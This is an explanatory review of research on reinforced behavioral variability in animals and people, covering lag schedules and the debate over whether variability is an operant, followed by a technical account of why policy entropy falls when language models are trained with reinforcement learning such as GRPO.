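The strictness of the schedule also affects how an animal varies its behavior. Under easy rules, animals tend to find a simple routine. Machado's pigeons, for example, settled into strict alternation between keys under a frequency-dependent schedule, which made reward less likely for whichever key they had pecked more often. In a study by Dracobly and colleagues, children arranged four colored blocks under a lag 4 schedule. Most varied their arrangements, but some similarly followed a fixed pattern that spanned several trials.

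An animal can meet a lag schedule by choosing each sequence at random or by rotating through a fixed list that is one sequence longer than the lag. Rotating earns food on every trial, while random responding sometimes repeats a recent sequence and so earns food with probability (1 − 1/N)ⁿ, where N is the number of possible sequences and n is the lag.

| Schedule | Possible sequences | Trials rewarded if responses are random | Length of the shortest rotation that always earns food |
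|---|---|---|---|
| Lag 2, four pecks | 16 | 88% | 3 sequences |
| Lag 5, four pecks | 16 | 72% | 6 sequences |
| Lag 8, four pecks | 16 | 60% | 9 sequences |
| Lag 5, eight pecks | 256 | 98% | 6 sequences |
| Lag 50, eight pecks | 256 | 82% | 51 sequences |

Repeating a fixed cycle of sequences always earns food more often than pecking at random, but under lag 50 a pigeon would have to remember 51 sequences of eight pecks in order. Random pecking doesn't require remembering them and still earns food on about four trials in five. Nergaard and Holth describe a similar effect under strict schedules, where earlier responses seem to stop guiding later ones and behavior starts to look random.

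Page and Neuringer's fourth experiment fits this account. Their pigeons earned food on a larger share of trials as the number of pecks per sequence increased from four to six to eight, although they did not mix left and right pecks significantly more within a sequence. Random pecking should produce this improvement because longer sequences are less likely to repeat by chance. Under lag 5, it would earn food on 72 percent of trials with four pecks, 92 percent with six and 98 percent with eight. If the birds had been memorizing sequences, they should have done worse with longer ones.

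Experimenters also have to choose a schedule that allows variability to change. *Persistence and Relapse of Reinforced Behavioral Variability* (Galizio, Frye and colleagues, 2018) used a lag 8 schedule with four-peck sequences because it was strict enough to produce a lot of variety but would still let variability rise or fall when other conditions changed.

Even under strict schedules, animals vary mainly within the set of responses that can earn food. Mook and colleagues first rewarded rats for varying four-press sequences in any way. They then rewarded only varied sequences that began with two right-lever presses, so only four of the 16 possible sequences could earn food. The rats came to start most sequences with two right presses but kept varying the rest. In another experiment, rats had five levers and keys and mostly ignored the two that did not count.

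### The pause between pecks

Variety also depends on whether there is a pause after each peck. In most of these experiments, the lights go out briefly after each peck, and pecks made during this pause do not count. In 1987, Morris compared pigeons with and without a two-second pause, using four pecks per trial and a lag 2 schedule in both conditions. Without the pause, fewer than 32 percent of the birds' sequences met the rule. With it, about 75 percent did, which is not far below the 88 percent expected from random pecking.

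*The Effects of Lag Value on the Operant Control of Response Variability* (Morris, 1989) repeated the comparison with six pigeons and lags of 2, 4 and 6. The pause again produced much more variability, and so did longer lags.

One possible explanation is that pigeons tend to peck rapidly at one key, producing runs such as LLLL, and a pause interrupts these runs. But Neuringer found a similar effect in rats pressing levers, where this explanation seems less convincing. With a lag 5 schedule and four presses per trial, a one-second pause greatly increased variability, and pauses of up to 20 seconds increased it only a little more. The rats also repeated presses on the same lever less often. Neuringer thinks such results suggest that remembering the previous response makes it harder to respond unpredictably. Nergaard and Holth consider the reason for the effect still unclear.

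The limit of four pecks per key and the lack of a pause probably both contributed to Schwartz's failure. Page and Neuringer used a pause in all their experiments except the direct repetition of his. Morris's birds did not have this limit, yet without a pause they did about as badly as Schwartz's.

### Varying on a signal

If rewards can control variability as they control lever pressing, animals should be able to learn when varying is rewarded. Page and Neuringer trained pigeons to produce sequences of five pecks on left (L) and right (R) keys that changed color after every ten rewards. With one color, a sequence earned food only if it differed from each of the last ten; with the other, only LRRLL earned food. The birds learned to vary with the first color and repeat with the second, and they switched when Page and Neuringer swapped the rules for the two colors.

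This experiment leaves open whether the birds had learned to vary in response to a signal or only to produce LRRLL in response to one. Denney and Neuringer (1998) resolved this by never requiring their rats to repeat a sequence. During one signal, only infrequent sequences earned food, while during the other, food came equally often whatever the sequence. Across 20 rats, U was high during the first signal and much lower during the second, and the difference was greatest just after the signals changed. When Denney and Neuringer removed the signals but kept both rules in force, variability immediately moved to the same intermediate level under both rules. A lasting change in arousal or hunger could not produce these results, because the same rats switched between high and low variability within a session.

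Rats can also learn to switch without lights or tones. Hopson, Burt and Neuringer (2002) alternated between rewarding five rats for varied four-press sequences and rewarding them only for LLLL, keeping the chance of food about equal in both periods. After each change, the rats gradually shifted toward the behavior that now earned food. They became more repetitive after the change to LLLL, which would not have happened if missing an expected reward simply made them more variable. They seem to have used the pattern of success and failure to detect which rule was in force.

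Pigeons also divide their behavior between varying and repeating according to how often each earns food. In a 1992 experiment by Neuringer, birds could earn food at any time for a four-peck sequence that differed from the last three or for one that matched any of them. The birds varied more often when a larger share of the food came from varying. Their choices were not perfectly proportional to the rewards, but a simulated bird that varied by pecking at random showed the same deviation, because some of its attempts to vary repeated an earlier sequence by chance.

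### People

People asked to produce random sequences usually do it badly. In many studies, participants called out "heads" and "tails" or digits in what they believed was a random order, and statistical tests easily distinguished their answers from chance. Neuringer pointed out that these participants had received no feedback. In his 1986 study, students typed ones and zeros on a keyboard, and their first 6,000 responses, made without feedback, were as easy to distinguish from chance as those in earlier studies.

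He then showed the students their scores on one statistical test of randomness. Once a student's responses passed that test, he added a second, and so on up to ten. By the end, the students' sequences were statistically indistinguishable from random ones on all ten tests. The sequences also passed some, but not all, of the other tests that the students had not trained on.

Feedback from ten tests contains much more information than a piece of food does. A student who learns that he alternates too often knows what to correct, so this experiment cannot show that reward alone would have been enough. Ross and Neuringer (2002) used conditions closer to the pigeons'. They asked college students to draw rectangles on a screen and told them only to earn points. Each of three groups earned points for keeping one feature of the rectangles (size, position or shape) about the same while varying the other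 two.

All three groups learned to vary and repeat the right features, though the only feedback on each drawing was whether it had earned a point. Many of the students could not state the rule afterwards, so people do not seem to need conscious knowledge of a rule to vary what it requires.

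## Is variability itself reinforced, or does it follow from withholding reward for repetition?

Both sides agree that animals vary more when a schedule requires it. Nergaard and Holth, critics of the idea that variability is an operant, call the finding highly reliable. The two sides disagree about whether food strengthens variation itself or strengthens many particular responses in turn, while missed rewards keep any one of them from taking over.

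Nergaard and Holth compare the problem to rewarding an animal for a faster heartbeat. The heart rate may rise, but perhaps only because the animal has learned to move around more. A change in behavior can therefore meet the rule for earning food even though the food reinforced something else.

### Four accounts

Neuringer holds that variability is a dimension of behavior, like force or rate. A rat comes to vary its sequences more when only varied sequences earn food, just as it comes to press harder when only hard presses do. Neuringer and Jensen suggest that an internal random process may produce the varied responses. Reward would then influence which responses the animal chooses among and how evenly it uses them, but not which one comes next. They accept that nobody can prove this from a record of behavior, because a fully determined process can also produce a sequence that looks random.

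Unlike force, which a single press has on its own, variability depends on how a sequence compares with other sequences. Under a lag schedule, the sequence LLRR may therefore earn food on one trial and nothing on the next.

Machado explains this variability by frequency-dependent selection. When rare responses are more likely to earn food than common ones, the rare ones grow stronger and the common ones weaken. A response that becomes common then loses its advantage, so the animal keeps changing what it does even though variability itself was not reinforced. Machado considers a rule that favors rare responses necessary for variability but not always sufficient.

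Barba's balance hypothesis adapts Machado's idea. A response that has just earned food is unlikely to earn it again for a while, so it loses strength, while responses the animal has not produced for a long time gain strength. Barba also proposes that reward acts on features within a sequence rather than on the whole sequence. Nergaard and Holth take a similar view but put more weight on the missed rewards. They describe the central process as "direct extinction of repetition".

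Doughty and Galizio propose that animals learn a higher-order class, a general way of responding learned from many examples. The relevant unit may be two successive pecks, which either stay on one key or switch keys. Of the 16 possible sequences of four pecks, two contain only stays (LLLL and RRRR), two contain only switches (LRLR and RLRL), and the other 12 contain both. A bird that only stays or only switches soon runs out of sequences that earn food, so it could learn from the schedule to mix the two. Reward would then act directly on variation, as Neuringer believes, but the variation would be within sequences.

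### A lag 1 schedule, trial by trial

Suppose a pigeon makes two pecks per trial, so there are four possible sequences, and a sequence earns food only if it differs from the previous one. The bird has just pecked RR. The table shows its next four trials under Neuringer's account, in which a random process uses all four sequences equally, and under frequency-dependent selection.

| Trial | Sequence and result | Variability as an operant | Frequency-dependent selection |
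|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LL, food | Food strengthens varying. The chance that LL comes next is still one in four. | Food strengthens LL, so LL is more likely to come next. |
| 2 | LL, no food | The random process happens to produce a repetition. Repeating earns nothing. | The bird repeats what has just worked. LL loses strength. |
| 3 | LR, food | The random process produces a different sequence, and food strengthens varying again. | With LL weaker, another sequence appears. Food strengthens LR, and LL can now earn food again. |
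| 4 | LL, food | The same happens as on trial 3. | LL still has some strength from trial 1 and now gains more, but it cannot earn food on the next trial. |

Either a random process or frequency-dependent selection could explain any single trial, but they predict different rates of repetition. If a random process chose each sequence, the bird would repeat its previous sequence on a quarter of trials, whether or not it had just earned food. Under frequency-dependent selection, it should repeat more often after earning food than after missing a reward.

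Some evidence supports the second prediction. Neuringer found that when rats made four presses per trial, they tended to start the next sequence on the lever where the last one had ended if they had just been rewarded, and were more likely to switch levers after a timeout. He later found that whole sequences were also more likely to recur immediately after a reward. But that experiment also rewarded some repetitions, so it is weaker evidence about schedules that reward only variation.

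Animals under a real lag 1 schedule often behave more simply than either column of the table suggests. Neuringer and Jensen acknowledge that animals under lag 1 or lag 2 tend to cycle through two or three sequences, apparently by remembering what they did last. They also describe a study in which budgerigars under lag 1 mostly used two calls, repeating a call that had earned food and switching after one that had not. A bird that strictly followed this pattern would earn food on every second trial, and its behavior would look much like the repetition and extinction that Nergaard and Holth describe.

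The dispute is therefore mainly about strict schedules, where memorizing a cycle becomes impractical. In a 1993 experiment by Machado, pigeons settled into patterns such as RRLLRRLL when the least frequent pair of pecks earned food. When the least frequent group of three earned food, they did not find the repeating pattern that would have worked best, and their pecking looked random. Neuringer and Jensen take this as a sign that a random process takes over when memory fails. Nergaard and Holth reply that the control of earlier responses over later ones may simply have become confused, which would not require a special process for producing randomness.

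### Does variability behave like other operants?

If variability is an operant dimension, whatever helps or disrupts other operants should affect it in the same way. Nergaard and Holth list several results that do not fit this prediction.

In 1991, Neuringer compared rats on a lag 5 schedule with rats that had to produce the sequence LLRR. Pauses within a sequence made the lag 5 rats more variable. The LLRR group did about as well as before with pauses of up to six seconds but much worse with longer ones. Reward usually has less effect on responses that come long before it, so pauses should make a sequence harder to learn.

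One explanation is that memory of the last press interferes with varying the next one. Neuringer and Jensen suggest another, that pauses may increase variability whatever the schedule rewards. This would fit the results from both groups, but it would also mean that some of the variety in these experiments does not come from rewarding variety. Nergaard and Holth argue that pauses make a sequence less likely to hold together as a unit, and therefore less likely to recur. The experiment does not rule out any of these explanations.

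Animals usually take longer to learn longer sequences, but Page and Neuringer's pigeons earned food more often when each trial required more pecks. Random pecking would produce the same improvement, so this result does not show that reward acts on variability itself.

Delayed reward also affects variation and repetition differently. Odum, Ward and colleagues (2006), in *The Effects of Delayed Reinforcement on Variability and Repetition of Response Sequences*, trained pigeons to repeat the sequence RRLL in one part of a session and to vary their sequences under a lag 10 schedule in the other. Delaying the food slowed responding about equally in both parts. It increased variability in the repeat part but did not change it in the vary part. The same difference appeared when the birds had to match any one of their previous three sequences in one part and differ from all three in the other, so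 the difficulty of producing one exact sequence cannot fully explain it.

Behavior that is already close to random cannot become much more random, which helps explain this difference. A disturbance that adds errors will disrupt a repeated sequence but may leave varied behavior almost unchanged. In a 2006 experiment, Wagner and Neuringer rewarded groups of rats for low, medium or high variability. Delaying the reward modestly increased variability in the low and medium groups and slightly decreased it in the high group. If delay weakens the influence of reward, behavior at both extremes should move toward the middle, as it did. This suggests that reward was helping to maintain the high variability, though it could have done so by strengthening rare sequences one at a time.

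Alcohol similarly impaired rats that had to repeat the sequence LLRR but not rats that had to vary. Galizio adds that feeding animals before a session or giving them free food during it does not readily disrupt varied responding either.

Alcohol does make rats more repetitive when variation depends on memory. In a radial-arm maze, several arms lead out from a central platform, each with a food pellet at the end. The experimenter does not replace the pellets, so a rat does best by remembering which arms it has visited. Rats given alcohol return to empty arms more often. The contrast suggests that rats under a lag schedule do not vary by remembering what they have already done.

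An experiment with people supports the same distinction. Neuringer and Voss taught participants to produce numbers between 0 and 1 in which each number determined the next:

next number = 4 × last number × (1 − last number)

Starting from 0.3, the next values in the series are 0.84, 0.54 and 0.99 (rounded). The series looks erratic, but anyone who remembers the last number and the rule can continue it. Pauses between responses made participants worse at producing such series, but had little or no effect when the same participants had learned to respond randomly.

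Such results are consistent with an internal random process, as Neuringer and Jensen hold, but they also fit the critics' accounts. Frequency-dependent selection requires only that rewards and missed rewards change how likely each response is, so it can occur even if the animal doesn't remember its last sequence. These experiments are therefore better evidence about the role of memory than about what reward strengthens.

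The result hardest to reconcile with Neuringer's account is that animals become more repetitive as reward approaches. With most operants, the behavior that earns food becomes more common just before the food arrives. In 1996, Cherot, Jones and Neuringer gave rats food for every fourth correct sequence and only a signal for the three before it. Rats that had to repeat a sequence became more accurate as food approached, while rats that had to vary became less variable and made more errors. Other researchers later found that larger rewards strengthened this effect.

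Neuringer and Jensen reply that reward has two effects. Requiring variation raises overall variability, and the rats that had to vary were much more variable throughout. But expecting food also makes behavior more repetitive. They compare this to training a hungry pigeon to stand still for food, which is very difficult because the food excites the bird. The explanation is reasonable, but it means variability can count as an operant even when it changes in the opposite direction from other operants.

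In the same experiment, the rats that had to vary were more variable in the first two sequences after food than in the next two. This counts against the simplest version of the critics' account, in which food strengthens the sequence that just earned it. If that were so, the rats should have been especially repetitive immediately after eating.

### The objection to the yoked control

Neuringer's main evidence is that pigeons varied their behavior much more under a lag 50 schedule than under yoked reward. He and his colleagues conclude from this that missed rewards did not cause the variation.

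Nergaard and Holth accept that the comparison rules out a general effect of irregular or delayed food, but object that it does not control for which responses go without food. Suppose a bird earned food on 70 percent of trials under lag 50. If it then pecked LLLLLLLL on every yoked trial, it would still get food on 70 percent of them. Under lag 50, the same behavior would earn nothing after the first trial. The lag schedule withholds reward from some responses but not from others, which psychologists call differential extinction. In the yoked condition, no sequence consistently goes unrewarded, and rare sequences have no advantage.

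A rule that rewards only new sequences necessarily withholds reward from repeated ones, so no control could remove this differential extinction while keeping the requirement to vary. Similarly, a rule that rewards only hard presses withholds reward from soft ones, yet psychologists still call force an operant dimension. The yoked control's failure to separate reinforcement of variability from extinction of repetition therefore cannot by itself show that variability is not an operant dimension.

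Nergaard and Holth recognize that every rule of this kind involves extinction, but argue that it matters more under a lag schedule. A rat that has learned to press hard seldom makes the soft presses that go unrewarded. Under a lag schedule, repeating what it has just done earns no food, so extinction continues even after long training.

### When almost every trial earns food

Page and Neuringer reported sessions in which pigeons earned food on every trial under a lag 5 schedule with eight pecks per trial. This counts against the idea that missed rewards keep an animal varying, which predicts that variability should fall when the animal hardly ever misses one. A bird pecking at random would miss a reward on only about one trial in 50, so more than a third of its 50-trial sessions would contain no missed reward.

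Nergaard and Holth reply that the birds may have found a routine. Pigeons with long experience of lag 1 and lag 5 schedules did develop fixed patterns in a study by Abreu-Rodrigues and colleagues. Under lag 10, they did not, and they earned far less food. But those birds made four pecks per trial, so the study does not show that Page and Neuringer's birds had memorized a cycle of eight-peck sequences. Nergaard and Holth also mention Machado's suggestion that birds merely adjust how often they switch keys, which seems more plausible than a memorized cycle. If a bird started equally often on either key and had a 50% chance of switching keys after each peck, all 256 sequences would be equally common.

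Even infrequent missed rewards could keep the rate of switching near that level. A bird that began to favor one key would repeat itself more and lose more food, which would push it back toward mixing the keys. In the yoked condition, nothing would correct the same preference. Sessions with almost no missed rewards make it unlikely that each new sequence is a response to a recent failure, but occasional failures could still prevent the bird from settling into a habit.

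Page and Neuringer had another reason to doubt that extinction explained their results. They had failed to teach pigeons to repeat an eight-peck sequence, so the birds seemed unlikely to have been repeating whole sequences until the food stopped. Nergaard and Holth answer that the birds could have been repeating something smaller, such as a single peck or a switch between keys.

There is some evidence for units smaller than the whole sequence. Reid taught rats a sequence of three presses and then changed either the first or the last press. The rats adjusted faster when the last press changed, which suggests that food acts most strongly on the press closest to it. Peleg, Martin and Holth found the same pattern under a lag 5 schedule. Doughty and Lattal also found habits in some pigeons that had to vary their sequences. For example, one bird usually started on the left key, and another often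 ended by pecking the same key twice. Such habits make some pecks easier to predict, but the sequence as a whole can still vary considerably.

### Persistence and relapse

If Neuringer's account is right, varied responding should also disappear and return under the same conditions as other operants. Galizio and colleagues trained pigeons under a lag schedule in two parts of a session and then stopped giving food in one. Variability fell only in that part, as it should if food had been maintaining it.

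In another experiment, Galizio and colleagues gave pigeons free food after extinction, and variability returned to its earlier level. Free food can also revive an extinguished ordinary operant, such as pecking a key. The birds got the food whatever they did, so the recovery could not have come from withholding food for repetition at that point. But the food may have revived many separate responses that the lag schedule had strengthened earlier, which would also fit frequency-dependent selection.

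Their third experiment was less favorable to Neuringer. It compared pigeons trained to vary with pigeons trained to repeat. After both groups had earned food in another way for a while, the researchers stopped that food too, and both groups became more variable. If losing the food had only brought back what the birds learned first, the pigeons trained to repeat should have become more repetitive, so the result suggests that the loss of food itself increased variability. Galizio and colleagues concluded that their experiments offered some evidence for both explanations.

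A later study with people, *An Investigation of Resurgence of Reinforced Behavioral Variability in Humans* (Galizio, Friedel and Odum, 2020), had the same problem. Participants again varied a feature of their behavior that they had earlier been rewarded for varying. But another feature also remained highly variable, so the loss of reward may have contributed to the variability.

*Relapse of Operant Variability* offers somewhat clearer support for Neuringer. Rats first responded under a lag 10 schedule in one part of a session and under yoked reward in the other, and varied about equally in both. They then had to repeat a sequence in a different setting. When they returned to the original setting and received free food, variability reappeared in the part where they had been required to vary. Their earlier level of variability cannot explain this, because it had been about as high under yoked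 reward. That equality is unusual, however, since many laboratories have found much less variability under yoked reward.

Reed's tone experiments also support treating variability as an operant. With the tone, U rose by about 15 percent under the lag schedule and by about 8 percent under another schedule that favored infrequent sequences. If the tone had simply strengthened the last sequence, it should have made rats more repetitive even when they had to vary. But Reed acknowledges that the tone may have helped rats keep track of what they had already done, so the results do not show that it strengthened variation directly.

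### Does a habit of varying carry over?

Testing animals in unfamiliar situations could help show whether they have learned a general habit of varying or a set of separately strengthened responses. In a study by Arnesen that Neuringer and Jensen describe, rats earned food for doing different things with an object, such as pushing it, climbing on it or poking their noses into it. Each of the ten sessions used a new object. Yoked rats spent the same time with the same objects but received food regardless of what they did. Arnesen then put each rat in an unfamiliar room with food hidden in or under 30 other objects. Rats that had learned to vary found more food than the yoked rats or a third group that had only been handled.

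A higher-order class of the kind Doughty and Galizio propose should produce this result. But many of the other rats stayed near the walls and froze when an object moved or made a noise. The training may have made rats less afraid of objects, or strengthened pushing and climbing in particular, without teaching them to vary in general.

Nergaard and Holth recommend removing the forced pauses and replacing sequences of pecks with clearly different movements, such as turning, rearing, pressing or pulling. A researcher could then see whether an animal repeated the movement that had just earned food and abandoned it when the food stopped. Holth reports this pattern in experiments with such movements, and Hou's early sessions showed a similar one.

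## Why does policy entropy fall when a language model is trained by reinforcement?

A pigeon under a lag schedule loses food when it repeats itself, whereas a language model in RLVR earns 1 for a correct answer however often it has already given it. The RLVR reward therefore neither encourages nor discourages variety among correct answers. A model could in principle stop giving wrong answers and keep all its correct ones in the same relative proportions. In practice those proportions change too, mainly because the standard update rule strengthens common answers more than rare ones for the same reward.

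### How an update changes entropy

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each option and turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If z(a) is the logit of option a, its probability is

π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b))

where the sum runs over all options b. The options are really tokens, but the mathematics is the same if each option is a whole answer, which makes it easier to follow.

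Training changes the logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were, so an answer gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. For small changes Δz,

change in π(a) ≈ π(a) × (Δz(a) − mean Δz)

where the mean weights each answer by its current probability.

GRPO belongs to a family of methods called policy gradient. The model samples an answer, and the update moves the logits in proportion to that answer's advantage. Averaged over all the answers the model might sample, the logit of answer a changes by

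Δz(a) = step size × π(a) × advantage(a)

The factor π(a) appears because the model samples a common answer more often and so is rewarded for it more often. For simplicity, the advantage here omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which only rescales the step for a single problem.

Entropy is minus the average of log π. Putting the changed probabilities into that definition and keeping only the terms proportional to Δz gives

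change in H ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz)

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts this result from earlier work by Liu. Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, which means that the more probable answers also tend to have the larger logit changes. Under policy gradient, Δz contains the factor π(a), so the covariance is more likely to be positive when common answers are correct.

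### An example with three answers

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a problem. It gives A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.1, and C with probability 0.3. A and B are correct, and C is wrong. The average reward is 0.7, so the advantage is 0.3 for each correct answer and −0.7 for the wrong one. One average update with a step size of 1 has the following effect.

| Answer | Probability before | Advantage | Logit change | Probability after |
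|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.600 | 0.3 | +0.18 | 0.675 |
| B, correct | 0.100 | 0.3 | +0.03 | 0.097 |
| C, wrong | 0.300 | −0.7 | −0.21 | 0.228 |

Each value in the last column is the old probability times the exponential of its logit change, divided by the sum of these products. The products are 0.718, 0.103 and 0.243, and their sum is 1.065. Entropy falls from 0.898 to 0.829 nats (the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms).

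The model is now right more often, but B has lost probability even though it earned the same reward as A. B's logit rose by 0.03, while the average logit rose by 0.048, mostly because of A. A second update lowers B's probability further, to 0.092, and lowers entropy to 0.756. This is the reverse of the frequency-dependent selection that Machado proposed for pigeons, in which common responses lose their advantage over rare ones.

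The covariance formula predicts a fall in entropy of 0.057 for the first update, but the actual fall is 0.069. The two differ because the formula is accurate only for small steps. With a step one tenth as large, the formula predicts a fall of 0.0057, and the actual fall is 0.0058.

B loses probability because of the update rule, not the reward. Natural policy gradient, an alternative rule, changes each logit by the step size times the advantage, without the factor π(a). The logits of A and B then both rise by 0.3, so their probabilities keep their ratio of six to one, and B's probability grows to 0.123. Entropy still falls, to 0.752, because C becomes much rarer. Cui and colleagues note that developers rarely use natural policy gradient on language models because it takes too much computation.

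### When reward raises entropy

Rewarding a rare answer can raise entropy. Suppose B is the only correct answer in the same example. The average reward is then 0.1, so B has an advantage of 0.9, and A and C each have an advantage of −0.1. One update changes the probabilities to 0.585 for A, 0.113 for B and 0.302 for C, and entropy rises from 0.898 to 0.922. Entropy would later fall toward zero as B became the usual answer and further reward concentrated probability on it.

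It also helps to look at single samples, since a real update uses the answers the model happened to give. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) splits the effect of one sampled token on entropy into its advantage and a quantity that depends only on the token and the probabilities at that point. For a softmax policy, the effect of sampling a is

−step size × advantage(a) × [π(a)(log π(a) + H) − Σ π(b)²(log π(b) + H)]

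In the original example, where A and B are both correct, this gives:

| Sampled answer | Share of samples | Effect of one sample on entropy | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 60% | −0.040 | −0.024 |
| B, correct | 10% | +0.071 | +0.007 |
| C, wrong | 30% | −0.133 | −0.040 |

The contributions add up to the −0.057 that the covariance formula predicts. One sample of B raises entropy by more than one sample of A lowers it, but the model samples A six times as often.

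Hao and colleagues similarly sort token updates into four cases. Rewarding a common token or penalizing a rare one lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare token or penalizing a common one raises it. In their formula, a token counts as common if its probability is above exp(−H), where H is the entropy at that position. For the three answers, this boundary is 0.41, so only A is common. At a position with an entropy of 0.25, a token needs a probability above about 0.78 to count as common.

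Real training differs from the example, in which penalizing the wrong answer lowered entropy more than rewarding the correct ones. When Hao and colleagues trained a model only on its correct answers, entropy collapsed rapidly, and when they trained it only on its wrong answers, entropy stayed high. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, also conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of the collapse. The example differs probably because its wrong answer, C, was rare, whereas most tokens in a real wrong answer had a high probability under the model. Penalizing those tokens spreads probability to their alternatives.

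GRPO gives rare successes extra weight by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight sampled answers, a correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only correct one and 0.38 if seven are correct. But the model has to produce the rare answer first, and an answer with a probability of one in 1,000 appears in fewer than one in 100 groups of eight.

On hard problems, the answers the model favors are often wrong, so its confidence is less correlated with the advantages. Hard problems should therefore lower entropy less than easy ones. When Cui and colleagues grouped problems by how often the model solved them, the covariance was higher for the easier groups, which fits this prediction.

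### How early entropy falls

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math), with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding tasks. They used GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ and PRIME, algorithms that differ mainly in how they estimate advantages. They added no term to the training objective to keep entropy up or to hold the model near its starting point, and they dropped problems whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong.

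Entropy fell sharply at the start and kept declining toward zero in all of these experiments, while accuracy rose quickly and then leveled off. On average over 11 runs of 2,400 update steps, 73 percent of the drop in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, the figures were 94 and 93 percent.

Xu and colleagues saw the same early drop in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, with most of the drop in the first 50 steps. They estimated each token's effect on entropy and found that the tokens that lowered it consistently outweighed those that raised it. The imbalance was largest in those 50 steps and shrank as entropy settled near zero.

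A minority of tokens accounts for much of this imbalance. For each token in the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues multiplied the log-probability's deviation from its batch average by the advantage's deviation from its own. The product averaged only 0.003 over all tokens, but 3.1 over the top 0.2 percent. Those few tokens contribute about twice the net total, so the remaining tokens' contributions sum to less than zero. Cui and colleagues therefore designed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that restrain only such tokens.

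The number of updates per batch also affects how fast entropy falls. GRPO often collects one large batch of answers and updates the model on it several times. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that these repeated updates move the policy further and so amplify the collapse. Jin and colleagues compared one, two and four updates per batch and found that more updates made entropy fall faster under the default settings. The extra updates improved accuracy on test problems by less than one percentage point.

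Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found almost the same fall in entropy with one update per batch as with eight. But they report using a learning rate nearly three times as high for the one-update methods, which could have hidden an effect of the extra updates. Their result still shows that entropy can collapse without reuse of old answers.

The choice of training problems also affects entropy. Jin and colleagues trained models on subsets of their data, selected either at random or as clusters of similar problems. Smaller subsets led to lower entropy, and clustered subsets led to lower entropy than random ones of the same size in all but one comparison. A model trained on about 600 problems was still about as accurate as one trained on about 17,000.

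### The entropy-performance curve

Cui and colleagues found that, within a run, accuracy on held-out problems followed policy entropy closely enough for a simple equation:

R = −a exp(H) + b

R is accuracy, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and training set. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.7, accuracy would be 44 percent at an entropy of 0.25 and 50 percent at an entropy of zero. Entropy cannot go below zero, so the highest accuracy the equation allows is b − a.

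With only two constants, the equation fitted more than 200 measurements per curve. For Qwen2.5-7B, the curve was the same under GRPO, RLOO and PRIME. Across the Qwen2.5 models, both constants changed smoothly with the number of parameters. Cui and colleagues also fitted the equation to only the first 36 training steps and used it to predict the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding.

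They conclude that the model trades entropy for reward and stops improving when it runs out of entropy. The forecasts are impressive and would save computation if they held up elsewhere, but a good fit cannot establish this conclusion. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly at first and then level off, so a plot of one against the other will be a smooth curve even if neither causes the other. In the three-answer example, accuracy also rises as entropy falls because the same changes in the logits produce both, although the update rule has no entropy term.

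The data may not test the exponential form well either. For a model whose entropy starts at 0.25, exp(H) falls from 1.28 to 1, and over that range it departs from a straight line by at most about 3 percent of the total change. A linear equation would fit such a run almost as well. Models that start with higher entropy would provide a better test.

The ceiling, b − a, also does not show where a run would end if its entropy stayed higher. These runs ended with entropy close to zero, so b − a is close to the accuracy at which they leveled off. Predicting that level early is still useful.

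Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a bonus for entropy whenever it fell below its level before training. Entropy first dropped, then recovered and fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 nevertheless kept rising and ended above that of the model trained without the bonus, so not every gain in accuracy requires a fall in entropy. The result comes from one model and a test of 30 problems, so it is weak evidence of how much the bonus helps in general.

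The relationship between entropy and average accuracy also varied between tests. Jin and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the two, which would be −1 if accuracy always rose as entropy fell. The correlations were between −0.15 and 0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks, −0.89 on a coding benchmark and 0.63 on a test of following instructions. The model had trained only on mathematics, so the reward did not target coding or following instructions.

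Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers, using different models or answers from other sources, have seen different entropy patterns, and that the equation may not be universal. When they controlled entropy directly, they found no relationship between the level they set and the model's performance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that entropy itself sets the upper limit on performance.

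### How well covariance predicts the change

The formula −Cov(log π, Δz) is close to a mathematical identity, so it must give approximately the right change in entropy when every logit change is known and small. In practice, researchers usually estimate the logit changes from the advantages, which can introduce large errors.

Cui and colleagues checked the policy gradient version on Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole answer as one option. They calculated the covariance within each group of answers and averaged it over the batch. The covariance stayed positive throughout training, large while entropy fell quickly and lower once the fall slowed. They fairly describe the curves for covariance and entropy change as having "highly similar dynamics", but they write in the abstract that the values "matched exactly". Two curves that start high and settle low can look alike even if one predicts the other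 poorly from step to step.

Hao and colleagues made a more demanding comparison, between estimated and measured changes in entropy in three models. The correlation for the covariance estimate was about zero in one model and 0.03 and 0.05 in the other two. They attribute this to the estimate's assumption that entropy is spread evenly across the problems in a batch. Their own formula works token by token and uses the token's probability and the entropy at that position. Its correlations were between 0.39 and 0.42, so it still accounts for less than a fifth of the variation.

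The newer formulas do not fully agree. Xu and colleagues derive theirs from Hao and colleagues' formula, but one has the factor 1 − π where the other has its square. This changes the estimated size of each token's effect but not its direction. The difference could still matter when many effects of opposite sign nearly cancel.

Cui and colleagues also derive their formula for plain gradient steps. Xu and colleagues trained their models with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter, so the real logit changes may differ from those in the formula.

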